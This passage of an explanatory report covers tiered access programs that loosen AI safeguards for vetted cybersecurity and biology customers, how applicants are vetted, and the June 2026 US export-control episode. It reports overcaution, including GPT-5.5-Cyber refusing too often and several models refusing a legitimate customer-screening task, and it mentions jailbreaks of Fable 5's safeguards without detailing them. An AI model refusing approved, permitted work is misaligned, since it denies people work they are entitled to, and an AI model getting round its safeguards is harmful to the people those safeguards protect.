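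### Daybreak and the Cyber Verification Program

The two largest live programs divide cybersecurity work in similar ways but treat new models differently. The table shows the tiers OpenAI listed at the end of November 2026 and those Anthropic listed in early December.

| Tier | Intended work | Models with reduced safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Standard | Secure coding, threat modeling, code review, patching and general defense | None |
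| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Sorting and assessing vulnerabilities, malware analysis, incident response, building attack detection, checking patches | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Advanced authorized security assessments and controlled vulnerability research | Blue's models, plus GPT-6.1 Sol and Terra, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol and Astra, and GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red with separate approval | Work that needs the newest specialized model | GPT-6 Cyber, in addition to Red's models |
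| Anthropic: Defense Access | Security operations, incident response, malware analysis, building attack detection, assessing and confirming vulnerabilities | Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testing, imitating real attackers, developing exploits and other attack tools | Same as Defense Access |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Authorized attack testing of critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers; research into the most severe techniques | Same as Defense Access |

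Anthropic offers the same models at every tier and varies what they will do, while OpenAI varies both the models and what they will do. An Anthropic customer with Defense Access can therefore analyze malware under reduced safeguards with Mythos 5.2, the company's newest Mythos model, but an OpenAI customer with Daybreak Blue who does the same work with GPT-6.2 Astra gets the standard safeguards.

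Anthropic's design gives ordinary defenders more help, but it relies on safeguards that can distinguish malware analysis from exploit writing within the same model. The company warns approved customers that they may still run into refusals and blocks on permitted work while it improves the safeguards. OpenAI's cruder design withholds some useful help from Blue customers, but a classifier's mistake does less harm when the strongest models still have all their safeguards.

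Both companies keep some prohibitions in every tier. Anthropic's include mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overwhelm a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious purpose. OpenAI's central prohibition is against compromising a system with malicious intent, without authorization, or beyond what the owner has authorized.

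A developer can often enforce a ban on an activity by reading the request, but a request rarely proves who owns the target. However, a ban on an activity also blocks legitimate uses. Anthropic's rule seems to exclude a company testing whether its own website would survive a denial-of-service attack. OpenAI's wording appears to allow this if the website really is the company's own.

### Why a newer model can keep its standard safeguards

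Approval for Daybreak Blue loosens safeguards on some of the models a customer can use, but not on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the cybersecurity capability level that the company calls Critical. A model can reach this level by finding unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and developing working exploits for them without human help.

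The evidence for this was strong. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into exploits. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version and used two previously unknown flaws. Security experts also watched it build a chain of exploits that took over a computer when the browser opened a web page.

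OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access to the model's advanced cybersecurity abilities. According to Fortune (2026), these testers included the US government and companies in the trusted access program, which OpenAI declined to name. A spokesperson said OpenAI would expand access through Blue once it was confident the model had "the right calibration". OpenAI acknowledged that Astra's safeguards would initially hinder defenders more than it intended.

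Under the break-even rule, the same customer can deserve different treatment on different models. The share of misusers among customers who pass Blue's vetting is the same whichever model they use. But if a new model can do things that no freely available model can, H rises, and a share that was acceptable for GPT-5.6 Sol may be too high for Astra. The benefit also rises, and customers go without it while the developer waits. The developer can wait until it knows more about the new model's safeguards, or limit access to customers who have passed stricter checks.

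By the end of November, OpenAI had done the latter. Blue users could get reduced refusals on GPT-6 Astra if their organization also had approval for Red. The same applied to GPT-6.1 Sol and Terra, but OpenAI didn't explain why in its list. For GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, the organization needed Red approval and also had to turn on Red for the request.

These arrangements change quickly. In June, OpenAI described the whole program as GPT-5.5 with default safeguards, GPT-5.5 with more precise safeguards, and GPT-5.5-Cyber. Five months later, only customers who already had GPT-5.5-Cyber could use it, and OpenAI planned to remove it from its API on February 1, 2027. Customers therefore can't learn much from tier names alone, and a developer should publish what each tier unlocks on each model.

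### Retraining a model or loosening its classifiers

Blue originally relied on loosened screening, and Red on retrained models. In OpenAI's August test, only retraining much increased the share of advanced attack requests that models completed, and the size of the increase varied by model. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%, far less than its successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, and researchers complained that GPT-5.5-Cyber still refused too often.

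In one OpenAI example, a user asks for a Mac program that bypasses password prompts and decrypts Chrome's stored cookies. Attackers use such cookies to take over accounts, and penetration testers need to know whether an attacker could get them. GPT-5.6 Sol refused, with or without the screening, and so did GPT-5.5-Cyber. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber began to explain how to do it.

Loosening a classifier takes much less work than retraining a model. The developer can reverse the change immediately and keep the model's trained refusals as a second barrier. A retrained model is a separate product that the developer has to test, secure and eventually replace, and a thief who gains access to it faces fewer refusals. It is also not always the better tool. On ExploitBench, GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access performed best within the standard limit of 300 steps, though the gap narrowed when OpenAI doubled the limit.

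Loosened classifiers therefore suit most defensive work, and a retrained model makes sense only when refusals still stop approved customers from doing their jobs. Red now uses both methods, reducing refusals on general-purpose models and unlocking the retrained ones. Customers admitted to Red still need separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber, the newest specialized model. Anthropic adjusts the safeguards on its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models and has no separate cybersecurity model in its tiers.

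### Off by default and limited to one field

After approval, someone usually has to turn access on before it takes effect. In Daybreak, an administrator has to enable it for particular users or projects. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, approved users then have to switch on reduced refusals themselves. Anthropic's larger customers assign access to particular staff roles or to workspaces, which are separate areas within an account. On Anthropic's individual and Team plans, access turns on automatically, and on Team plans it covers every user.

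A security company may have hundreds of employees who use the same AI service to write emails or ordinary software. Reduced safeguards don't help with that work, but they would let a stolen account or a malfunctioning agent do more damage. Keeping full safeguards on for that work removes this risk with almost no effect on honest users. It may also help with monitoring, because switching to reduced safeguards for a request shows that the user meant to do security work.

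Both companies also limit approval to one field. Anthropic says its Cyber Verification Program leaves the safeguards for biology and other fields unchanged. This is technically simple because the company runs a separate classifier for biology. A penetration tester's credentials are not evidence of a need to work with biological viruses. For a customer with no such need, B is zero, so the tolerable share of misusers is also zero.

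### Matching checks to risk in biology

Biology requests are harder to sort because a harmless-looking request can produce something dangerous. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) argues that nobody can yet reliably predict what a new biological design will do, so filters can miss threats that don't resemble known ones. It recommends three levels of customer checks instead.

Carter and Butchello (2026) take a similar approach in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Their framework covers specialized models trained on biological data, such as those that design proteins. They sort whole tools by risk and then consider how users will get them. A developer can give users the full model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training), or keep the model on its own servers and let users send requests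 through an application programming interface (API).

| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2: Low | General model trained on many kinds of proteins or genomes, with no laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
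| 3: Medium | Designs versions of a common gene-therapy virus that evade existing immunity | Legitimate users with a reason to need the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4: High | Trained on genomes of dangerous pathogens and validated with new laboratory data | Legitimate users with a specific project that requires it | Legitimate users with a reason to need the tool |

For the lightest check, the developer confirms an email address or phone number and the user's link to a relevant institution. A user who must show a reason for access also needs to pass a stronger identity check, such as a video call, and show some connection to the scientific community. At the strictest level, the developer verifies the project itself, for example through grant documents or a colleague who knows the plans.

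API access needs lighter checks than access to the weights because the developer can monitor use, keep its safeguards in place and cut someone off. The developer can do none of this once a user has downloaded the weights. Anthropic restricts access further in Claude Security, whose users can't prompt the model.

Companies that make DNA to order run stricter checks than these. For dangerous sequences, they often ask for signed approval from the customer's biosafety officer. Carter and Butchello ask for less because an AI tool supplies a design, not physical material. Someone misusing the tool would still have to make the organism and get it to work, which lowers H. Carter and Butchello warn that tools connected to laboratory robots may need more oversight.

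Assigning the risk level is the hardest step, and there is no settled method for it. Carter and Butchello recommend starting with a rubric from RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. They would also raise a tool's level if it uses new experimental data, produces designs unlike anything in nature or works across many organisms. Most developers lack the knowledge of how biological weapons are made that a full assessment requires. The framework draws on interviews, case studies and a workshop. Carter and Butchello did not test whether its checks keep out people who would misuse the tools.

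They worry more about legitimate users. Checks of institutional standing tend to favor people at rich, established universities over those at newer or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. Several of the experts they interviewed wanted flexible criteria, and one wanted a human rather than an automated check to review the applicant's information. Developers may also be reluctant to take part. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a blog post by a University of Virginia academic who serves on promotion committees, points out that universities reward researchers for releasing models openly. Researchers get little credit for managed access and have to maintain a service.

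Restrictions can also apply earlier, to a model's training data. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose five levels for new pathogen data and would leave the vast majority of biological data unrestricted. The strictest level covers data that could teach a model to make viruses with pandemic potential spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity. They cite evidence that leaving viral data out of the training of the biological models ESM3 and Evo 2 made them worse at tasks involving viruses. However, they found that further training on human-infecting viruses improved Evo 2's predictions, so the restriction works only if outsiders can't get the missing data. They would lift the restriction for any pathogen causing a major outbreak, when sharing data quickly could save many lives.

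## Setting the criteria and choosing who applies them

Once a developer knows what a tier unlocks, it has to decide who qualifies. Under the break-even rule, a good criterion either lowers the share of misusers among approved customers or picks out the customers who gain most from access. Every criterion also turns away some honest applicants. A government can also decide who qualifies, as the US government did in some cases in June 2026.

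### The possible criteria

The most obvious criterion is the kind of work an applicant does. Anthropic describes its Cyber Verification Program as built for defense, so an organization whose main business is something else may not be eligible. A company's line of business is usually easy to look up, but a criminal can easily register a company that claims to test security.

A developer can also ask whether the applicant needs the tier, as Anthropic does for Specialized Access. This limits how many people have dangerous access without the developer having to judge anyone's honesty. But applicants may not know what the model will refuse at a lower tier until they have used it. Anthropic partly solves this by giving people who apply for a higher tier any lower tier they qualify for while it reviews the rest of the application.

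Proof of competence, such as a certificate or published research, helps identify people who will make good use of a tier. It is poor evidence of good intentions, because a criminal can pass a hacking exam. Requiring it may still reduce harm, since unskilled attackers probably gain the most from a model that writes exploits, and a competence test keeps them out. An expert attacker who passes could already do some of the work without the model.

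Someone who steals an honest customer's account can also cause harm, so Anthropic requires organizations to attest to security controls that get stricter with each tier. Defense Access requires multi-factor authentication, meaning a second proof of identity besides a password. Customers must also replace their API keys, the codes that let software use an account, at least every seven days. From December 15, 2026, the login method must resist phishing, and Anthropic will no longer allow long-lived keys. Red Team Access adds company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network traffic and background checks. Specialized Access adds single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices.

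Anthropic also considers the laws of the country an applicant operates in, the risk of diversion there, and the risk that someone could compel the applicant to hand over access. Good conduct does little to help with this part of the assessment, because an applicant can't change what a government has the power to demand.

The remaining criterion is who the work is for. A trustworthy security firm may still deliver an exploit to an untrustworthy client. By default, Anthropic's approval therefore covers only work on a customer's own code, products and systems, and independent bug hunting under the rules of a company's reward program. Work for clients needs a second approval.

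### Anthropic's evidence lists

To get Defense Access, an organization verifies its identity, describes its security work and attests to its controls. Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic asks for much more for Red Team Access, the tier that allows exploit writing, and the requirements depend on the kind of applicant.

| Applicant | What Anthropic asks for |
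|---|---|
| In-house red team (a company's own staff who attack its systems to test them) | Proof of the company's security program; the team's name, leader and approximate size; confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance; and one proof of skill: certified testers, public research or talks, or a redacted test report |
| Cybersecurity or testing firm | One of these in the firm's own name: authority to assign CVE numbers, full membership in FIRST, a recent CVE credit, or a testing accreditation such as CREST, CHECK or FedRAMP 3PAO |
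| Smaller testing firm with none of those | Business registration at least a year old; public information about its testing services; at least two certified testers; and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months |
| Government red team | The same as an in-house team, but without proof of a security program |

CVE is a public catalog of software flaws, and a CVE credit names whoever found the flaw. FIRST is an international association of teams that respond to security incidents. An in-house team can prove its company has a security program by showing an auditor's report, an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, the cybersecurity section of the company's annual report, or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. Operators of critical infrastructure can instead cite a legal security obligation in their sector, but they must also show their listing in the sector's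 registry.

These lists tell applicants what to prepare, and most of the items come from sources the applicant doesn't control. The items vary greatly in difficulty. A firm with one recent CVE credit doesn't need any of the four items that a smaller firm without one has to collect. A firm could earn that credit with help from Fable 5.1, which it can use to look for vulnerabilities without special approval. Anthropic says that matching a row doesn't guarantee approval, so its reviewers can ask for more.

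The list for testing firms also covers only the first of the two approvals they need. Anthropic treats penetration testing for clients as external use. To register it as a managed service, the firm explains who operates the model and what clients receive, and a company officer signs off. Clients can receive finished reports that the firm's staff have reviewed, but they can't prompt the model or see its raw answers. Firms can also apply to build Claude into a defensive product, but Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt or direct the model.

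### Reasons for refusal

In October 2026 Anthropic published a list of reasons why an organization might not get access: the nature of its work, whether Anthropic could verify it, the environment it operates in, who its work is ultimately for, and the tier it wanted. Anthropic warned under the fourth reason that it takes "a more cautious approach" toward organizations that primarily serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

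Anthropic's stated reason was that such customers are more likely to pass on the capabilities or use them for something else. An exploit that a contractor writes to test a defense ministry's network would also work against another country's network, and an intelligence agency has a reason to keep it. Secrecy would also make it hard for Anthropic to find out about this kind of reuse.

The rule can hinder legitimate defensive work, because armies and police forces also have networks that foreign states try hard to break into. Anthropic softened the rule by promising caution instead of a ban. It also has a separate evidence list for government red teams, so a ministry that tests its own systems seems to have a clearer path than a contractor that builds tools for several agencies. But "more cautious" could mean an extra question or an almost certain rejection, and a contractor can't tell which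 from the list. A later version of the program's page left out the whole list, so it is unclear whether reviewers still use it.

Anthropic was also to let existing customers in Project Glasswing move to Specialized Access without a new approval for the models they already used. By contrast, the FDA made doctors and pharmacies enroll again when it redesigned the fentanyl program. Glasswing's members may well deserve the top tier, but admitting them automatically means that only later applicants are judged by the new criteria.

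### The biology programs

OpenAI has several access routes for biologists. Trusted Access for Biology Research gives vetted organizations its mainline models, while GPT-Rosalind is for frontier research that needs the company's most capable biology models. The Life Science Research Special Access Program is for selected institutions that already have a service agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI says it considers these institutions' biosafety controls, security and intended use. Its models then give approved institutions more detailed answers on dual-use topics but still block anything associated with weapons.

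For Trusted Access, OpenAI requires applicants to have a verifiable identity, a link to their organization and the authority to apply on its behalf. The research must also fit the institution's mission. A vaccine company that wants to design vaccines easily meets this requirement, while a software company that suddenly takes up virology would have to justify the work. The permitted uses are broad and include drug development, public health, supervised teaching and investors' research before backing a biotech company.

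OpenAI's terms also address the risk that an honest organization employs a dishonest scientist. The customer attests that it has a way to report misconduct, basic controls such as periodic access reviews, and a named person who watches for insider threats. It must tell OpenAI about any suspected misuse or unauthorized access within 24 hours. If the customer breaks the terms and someone else suffers a loss, the customer must cover OpenAI's resulting costs, unless it is a government body that can't legally agree to this.

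These criteria leave more to the reviewer's judgment than Anthropic's cybersecurity lists. An applicant can check in advance whether its business registration is a year old, but not whether OpenAI will find its biosafety controls good enough. Some vagueness is hard to avoid because biology has no close equivalent of a CVE credit. A published list of acceptable documents, such as a grant award or a biosafety committee's approval, would still help honest applicants.

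Anthropic's equivalent, the Life Sciences Verification Program, has been slower to open. The company was cautious partly because of a test of Mythos 5 on adeno-associated viruses, which carry gene therapies into cells. The model had to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell, using unpublished candidates from Dyno Therapeutics. Anthropic found that its Mythos-class models beat specialized protein models without training for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus, although Anthropic noted that shell assembly is the simplest trait to predict.

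In June, Anthropic planned to admit a small number of researchers within weeks. In August, it announced that it had enrolled the first participants, in partnership with the US government. On the same day, it offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to scientists around the world, but those working in biology and chemistry could use only its weaker Opus models for their research. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, it promised to expand the program to more life scientists, though it was then offering the model only to a set of US organizations.

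### Who the rules leave out

Anthropic offers individuals only Defense Access. A freelance bug hunter can use it to confirm that a flaw is real, but developing exploits requires Red Team Access, which is for organizations. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research is also for organizations, so an independent biologist can't join, however good the project is. There are reasons to favor organizations, which have other employees who may notice misuse, a reputation to lose and often enough money to pay damages. But some excellent security researchers work alone, and excluding them removes part of the tier's intended benefit.

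New firms face a similar problem. Two experienced testers who leave a large company to start their own must wait a year for their registration to qualify, unless the new firm earns a CVE credit or an accreditation first. A consultant who works alone can never meet the two-tester rule, so they need a CVE credit or an accreditation to qualify. Anthropic could make exceptions for founders with a long public record, but that record is in the founders' own names, and Anthropic wants evidence in the applicant's name.

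Open-source maintainers, who look after freely available software that many companies depend on, can get Defense Access as individuals. This probably covers most of their needs, since they mainly have to understand and fix reported flaws. Red Team Access requires a project to have an organization behind it, but many projects consist of a few volunteers with no company, annual report or security certificate.

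Applicants abroad can miss out on access for reasons unrelated to their qualifications. The program requires a paid plan or a linked cloud account, so people in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its services can't apply. Elsewhere, a security team may face doubts about what its government could force it to hand over. Anthropic's October list didn't name the countries that worried it. Naming them would have been blunt, but it would have saved some applicants from applying with no chance of success.

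A developer can reduce these losses by accepting several kinds of proof for the same fact, as Anthropic does for skill. Someone without an expensive certificate can submit a conference talk or a redacted report instead. Anthropic could extend this approach to individuals by letting an established organization vouch for them and share responsibility, though the organization would need a reason to take that risk.

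### The June 2026 restrictions

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that let the federal government examine the most advanced AI models for up to 30 days before release. The order described participation as voluntary. A classified threshold determines which models it covers, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week after the order.

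On June 12, Anthropic received an export control directive from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company understood the concern to be a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which turned out to be the one Amazon's researchers had found. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

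The directive was aimed at foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. That cut off American companies too, including the Glasswing partners that were using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own software. Nationality was also a poor guide to risk, since the directive excluded a security engineer at a London hospital but would have let an American criminal keep using the models.

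Next, on June 26, OpenAI announced that, at the administration's request, it would release its new model GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the administration had approved. OpenAI didn't name the customers, who numbered about 20, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman had spoken with Lutnick about the release two days before the announcement. OpenAI said the model didn't cross the company's risk threshold and was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks.

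Hours later, Anthropic announced that the government had cleared Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The approval followed two weeks of intensive negotiations, according to *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders* (Constantin, 2026). Fable 5 stayed offline, even though it was the same model with more safeguards. That decision makes sense if officials trusted a short list of known organizations more than they trusted Fable 5's classifiers to stop misuse by the general public.

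The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick confirmed the change on X (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. It had also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, faster warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Mythos 5 was still open only to a set of US organizations, and Anthropic was negotiating to restore access for its other Glasswing partners.

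### The arguments over government review

Governments have a plausible security case for getting involved. Anthropic said Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Its safeguards on Fable 5 had held up well in testing, but in a short initial trial the UK AI Security Institute had made progress toward a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behavior. A government may also know from its intelligence agencies which foreign groups are trying to get access. It would be odd to leave the decision entirely to a company that earns money from keeping the model on sale.

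The dispute was about whether the evidence justified these particular controls. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Anthropic rejected this, citing its tests of weaker models. Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert and Facebook's former security chief, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and agreed with Anthropic. He told reporters that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry believed the controls had a factual basis.

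The public evidence supports Anthropic's account better than the administration's. Anthropic named the models it had tested, so outsiders with the report could check its claim. It also said that researchers at the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. However, we have only Anthropic's description of the researchers' opinion, and officials may have had classified reasons for concern.

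Other critics objected to the process. According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, complained that the administration was deciding "company by company" who could use the newest models, without any law or oversight. OpenAI complied but said that this kind of government process shouldn't become "the long-term default". Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only under a law with clear, fair and transparent procedures.

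Kahn (2026) argues in *Anthropic's Fable model is back* that the United States was running a licensing system while officially denying it, and that officials were apparently making up the rules as they went. He also thinks the episode taught customers, especially in Europe, not to depend on American models for anything essential. Many of them would look to open models, the best of which are Chinese. Users can strip the safeguards from open models, so restrictions that drive customers to them could backfire.

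Some of this happened because there was no agreed way to judge a jailbreak. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each one on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily an attacker could use it and how easily others could discover it. If officials and the company had agreed on such a scale before June, they could at least have argued about a score. But Anthropic has an interest in low scores, and it was drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners.

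The government has kept a role since the emergency controls ended. In July, Kahn cited a Financial Times report that officials and AI companies were working on voluntary cybersecurity standards for releasing new models. Mythos 5.1 launched in September for US organizations only, while Anthropic coordinated with the government on adding others. Anthropic's current rules have no general restriction to US applicants, but the company and the US government still review every Specialized Access application together. The government also helped develop Anthropic's biology program.

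### Developer, government or outside body

Developers have practical advantages in choosing customers because they know what a model can do and which requests the classifiers will block, and they can change a customer's access immediately. They can also decide quickly. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, although high demand has slowed Red Team reviews. It sets no target for Specialized Access, where the government takes part.

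The main weakness is that a company answers to nobody outside for an individual decision. OpenAI can suspend or end access to its biology program "in its sole discretion". Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, ideally with better evidence, but Anthropic also decides the second application. A company's commercial interest could also bias it toward approving a large customer. An organization that one company rejects can apply to a competitor with different standards.

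A government can set one standard for all AI companies, and courts and legislators can hold it to account if the standard is in law. The June controls had neither advantage. The administration negotiated separately with each company, and the Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a national security risk after a dispute over military uses of AI. Even if that dispute didn't affect the June decisions, outsiders had no published rule to check them against. Governments also tend to favor their own citizens, and their spy agencies may want the same exploits that the program is supposed to keep from attackers.

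The European Union's arrangement is more predictable. According to RUSI's commentary, the EU's AI Office can demand information from developers and evaluate their models under powers set out in published law. But those powers concern the models and don't determine which security firm should get access to an exploit-writing tier. The FDA's record with fentanyl is another reason not to expect too much from legal authority alone, since the agency took years to get useful data from the manufacturers.

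An outside body could keep the decision separate from both sales and politics. The RUSI commentary argues for shared, published frameworks that would define terms such as "trusted partner" and set out the criteria for earning that status and what triggers a government review. Possible venues it names include the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and RUSI's own Secure Access to Frontier AI Taskforce. The commentary mostly concerns governments and independent evaluators, but customers would benefit from the same openness. A common standard would also make it harder for a government to pressure one company at a time.

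Nobody has yet shown that an outside body can do this for AI access. RUSI's commentary concedes that standards bodies are slow and suggests starting with minimum disclosure rules and a shared vocabulary. An outside body would also need funding, and if that came from developers or applicants' fees, the conflict of interest would partly return. It would need private information about models and attackers, which companies and governments may not want to share.

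A sensible compromise would divide the work between developers, an outside body and governments. Developers could decide on lower tiers under published criteria, while the outside body audits a sample of their decisions and hears appeals. Governments could advise on the few applicants whose access would pose a national security risk, within a time limit set by law and with written reasons where secrecy allows. Anthropic's current program already decides on the lower tiers itself and involves the government at the top, but it has no independent appeal.

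Outside organizations also do some of the vetting. When Anthropic accepts a CREST accreditation or an ISO certificate, it relies on someone else's assessment of a firm's skill or security. Those assessors could add questions about AI access, such as how a firm proves that a client owns the target and who reviews the model's output. This would be quicker than building a new institution, but it wouldn't help researchers working alone who can't afford an accreditation.

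## Checking identity, affiliation and purpose

Clear criteria are useful only if the developer can tell who meets them. Anyone applying on behalf of an organization makes four claims: that they are a real person, that the organization exists, that they belong to it, and that they will use the model as they say. Each claim needs its own check, because an applicant can tell the truth about three of them and lie about the fourth.

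Companies that make DNA to order already have to check customers' claims about identity, affiliation and purpose. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* (Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian, 2026) compares four sets of rules and guidance from 2024. Under all four, sellers should verify every customer's identity. When an order contains a "sequence of concern", meaning DNA that could help someone build a dangerous biological agent, the seller should also verify the customer's legitimacy and the planned use.

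### One application, from form to decision

Suppose a five-person penetration-testing firm wants Red Team Access to Anthropic's models. Anthropic accepts one application per organization, and an owner or administrator of the firm's account has to submit it. That person signs in to an online portal and chooses to verify as a business. Choosing "individual" would limit the application to Defense Access.

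The administrator then passes a photo ID check and enters the firm's legal name, address and registration number. Next, the administrator describes the firm's work, attests to its security controls and provides proof of skill. This firm has no accreditation and has not been credited with finding a published flaw, so it must submit everything on Anthropic's longer list for small firms.

Anthropic prefers evidence that it can check without relying on the applicant. A link to a certification body's directory is good evidence, but a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. The firm's own website is enough for a few items, such as a description of its testing services. The name on each document has to match the applicant's. The administrator can't edit or cancel the application after submitting it.

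Anthropic aims to email its decisions within two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, so the firm may be able to start defensive work while it waits for the second decision.

After approval, the administrator can add other members of the testing team named in the application without applying again. Anthropic's published steps include an ID check only for the person who applies. For the other testers, Anthropic relies on the firm's attestation that it runs background checks.

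### Is the person real?

The usual check compares a photo ID with a live picture of the applicant's face. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* requires an original physical document, such as a passport or driver's license, and excludes scans, digital licenses on a phone, and employee badges. An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the images. OpenAI also uses Persona for individual applicants, and Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that OpenAI considers other signals, such as the health of the applicant's device.

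The identity check is probably the cheapest of the four to run, because it is mostly automated and banks already use the same services. The main drawback for applicants is the loss of privacy. Anthropic says it doesn't copy the images they submit, but its staff can view them through Persona when necessary, for example to review an appeal.

Some honest people fail identity checks for trivial reasons. OpenAI's listed causes include blurry or expired documents, selfies that don't match the ID, and details that differ from those on the account. Most of these applicants can fix the problem and try again.

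Others pass the ID check but still can't get in. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, an applicant describes passing Persona's check and then repeatedly seeing a message that OpenAI couldn't verify their identity or that their account was ineligible. Anthropic had verified the same person immediately. *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification* reports that another user, who had been in OpenAI's program since April, got the same message after opening a new account on the advice of OpenAI's support staff.

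These applicants may have run into a software fault, or OpenAI may have had reasons it didn't share. They can't find out which, because OpenAI doesn't let its support staff describe the checks behind a rejection or override it. Secrecy makes it harder for attackers to learn what to fake, but it also hides the company's mistakes. OpenAI has admitted to one. After correcting a technical fault in its verification process, it removed access from some individual Daybreak Blue accounts, apologized, and asked the users to apply again.

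A criminal with a genuine passport and no record will pass an identity check. Checking names against government watchlists catches some known offenders, but Carter and colleagues report that most countries have no sanctions list of their own. Common names also produce false matches, especially names not originally written in the Latin alphabet.

### Does the organization exist?

A developer can look up a registration number in a public company register in minutes, but the entry proves only that somebody registered the company. Anthropic's one-year rule for small testing firms stops an attacker from applying with a company set up the week before, though the attacker can still wait or buy an older company.

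DNA sellers look for signs that an institution does real scientific work. Carter and colleagues describe forms and guidance from IBBIS, a Geneva nonprofit that supports DNA screening. An early draft of its order form required established institutions to have a biosafety officer or similar professional approve the order. Reviewers pointed out that some reputable laboratories, including ones funded by the Institut Pasteur, have no formal approval process. IBBIS now recommends that such laboratories show at least two other signs of legitimacy, such as legal registration, biosafety training or a government permit.

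### Does the person belong to it?

Most checks of affiliation start with the email address. If the domain belongs to the organization, the applicant probably has an account there. Anthropic gets somewhat stronger evidence from applicants who use Claude through a cloud provider, because they have to run a command that proves they administer the organization's cloud account.

Both methods can let in someone who has stolen a login, and an email check can let in a former employee whose mailbox still works. An email check can also count against honest people. DNA sellers told Carter and colleagues that, in parts of sub-Saharan Africa, even scientists at well-established universities commonly write from personal accounts.

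A phone call can settle many doubtful cases if the developer finds the number itself. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026), a paper on fraud committed with generative AI, recommends verifying people only through a contact that the checker has confirmed independently, never through a number or link supplied in the conversation. The developer could, for example, call the main office of the applicant's firm and ask for the head of security. The call takes staff time, and it still fails if the person who answers is part of the scheme.

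### Language models as screeners

Acelas, Palya and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening*, tested whether language models could do the tedious part of this work. They built 41 customer profiles from real researchers with publications, patents or press coverage, and gave each an imaginary order for a sequence of concern. The screener had to check the customer's affiliation, type of institution and email domain, consult US sanctions and export control lists, and search for earlier work that would explain the order.

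The researchers tested five models, first with only web search and then with research and sanctions databases added. Two of the study's coauthors did the same screening by hand. For every check except the search for earlier work, the screener could flag a concern, clear the customer or call the evidence insufficient.

The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the databases, made the right choice 90.2% of the time, compared with 89.0% for the two people. Screening with the model cost $1.18 per customer, compared with $14.04 by hand, and $1.08 of the $1.18 paid for a person to read the model's report and decide on the order. At those rates, screening 10,000 applicants would cost about $140,000 by hand and $12,000 with the model, before follow-up questions. The researchers excluded several other models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, because they often refused the task over biosecurity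 concerns.

The study was too small to reliably detect accuracy differences below about 10 percentage points. The lead author decided which answers were correct and could see who had given them. Every profile belonged to someone with a public record of research, so accuracy would probably be lower for students, technicians and new companies.

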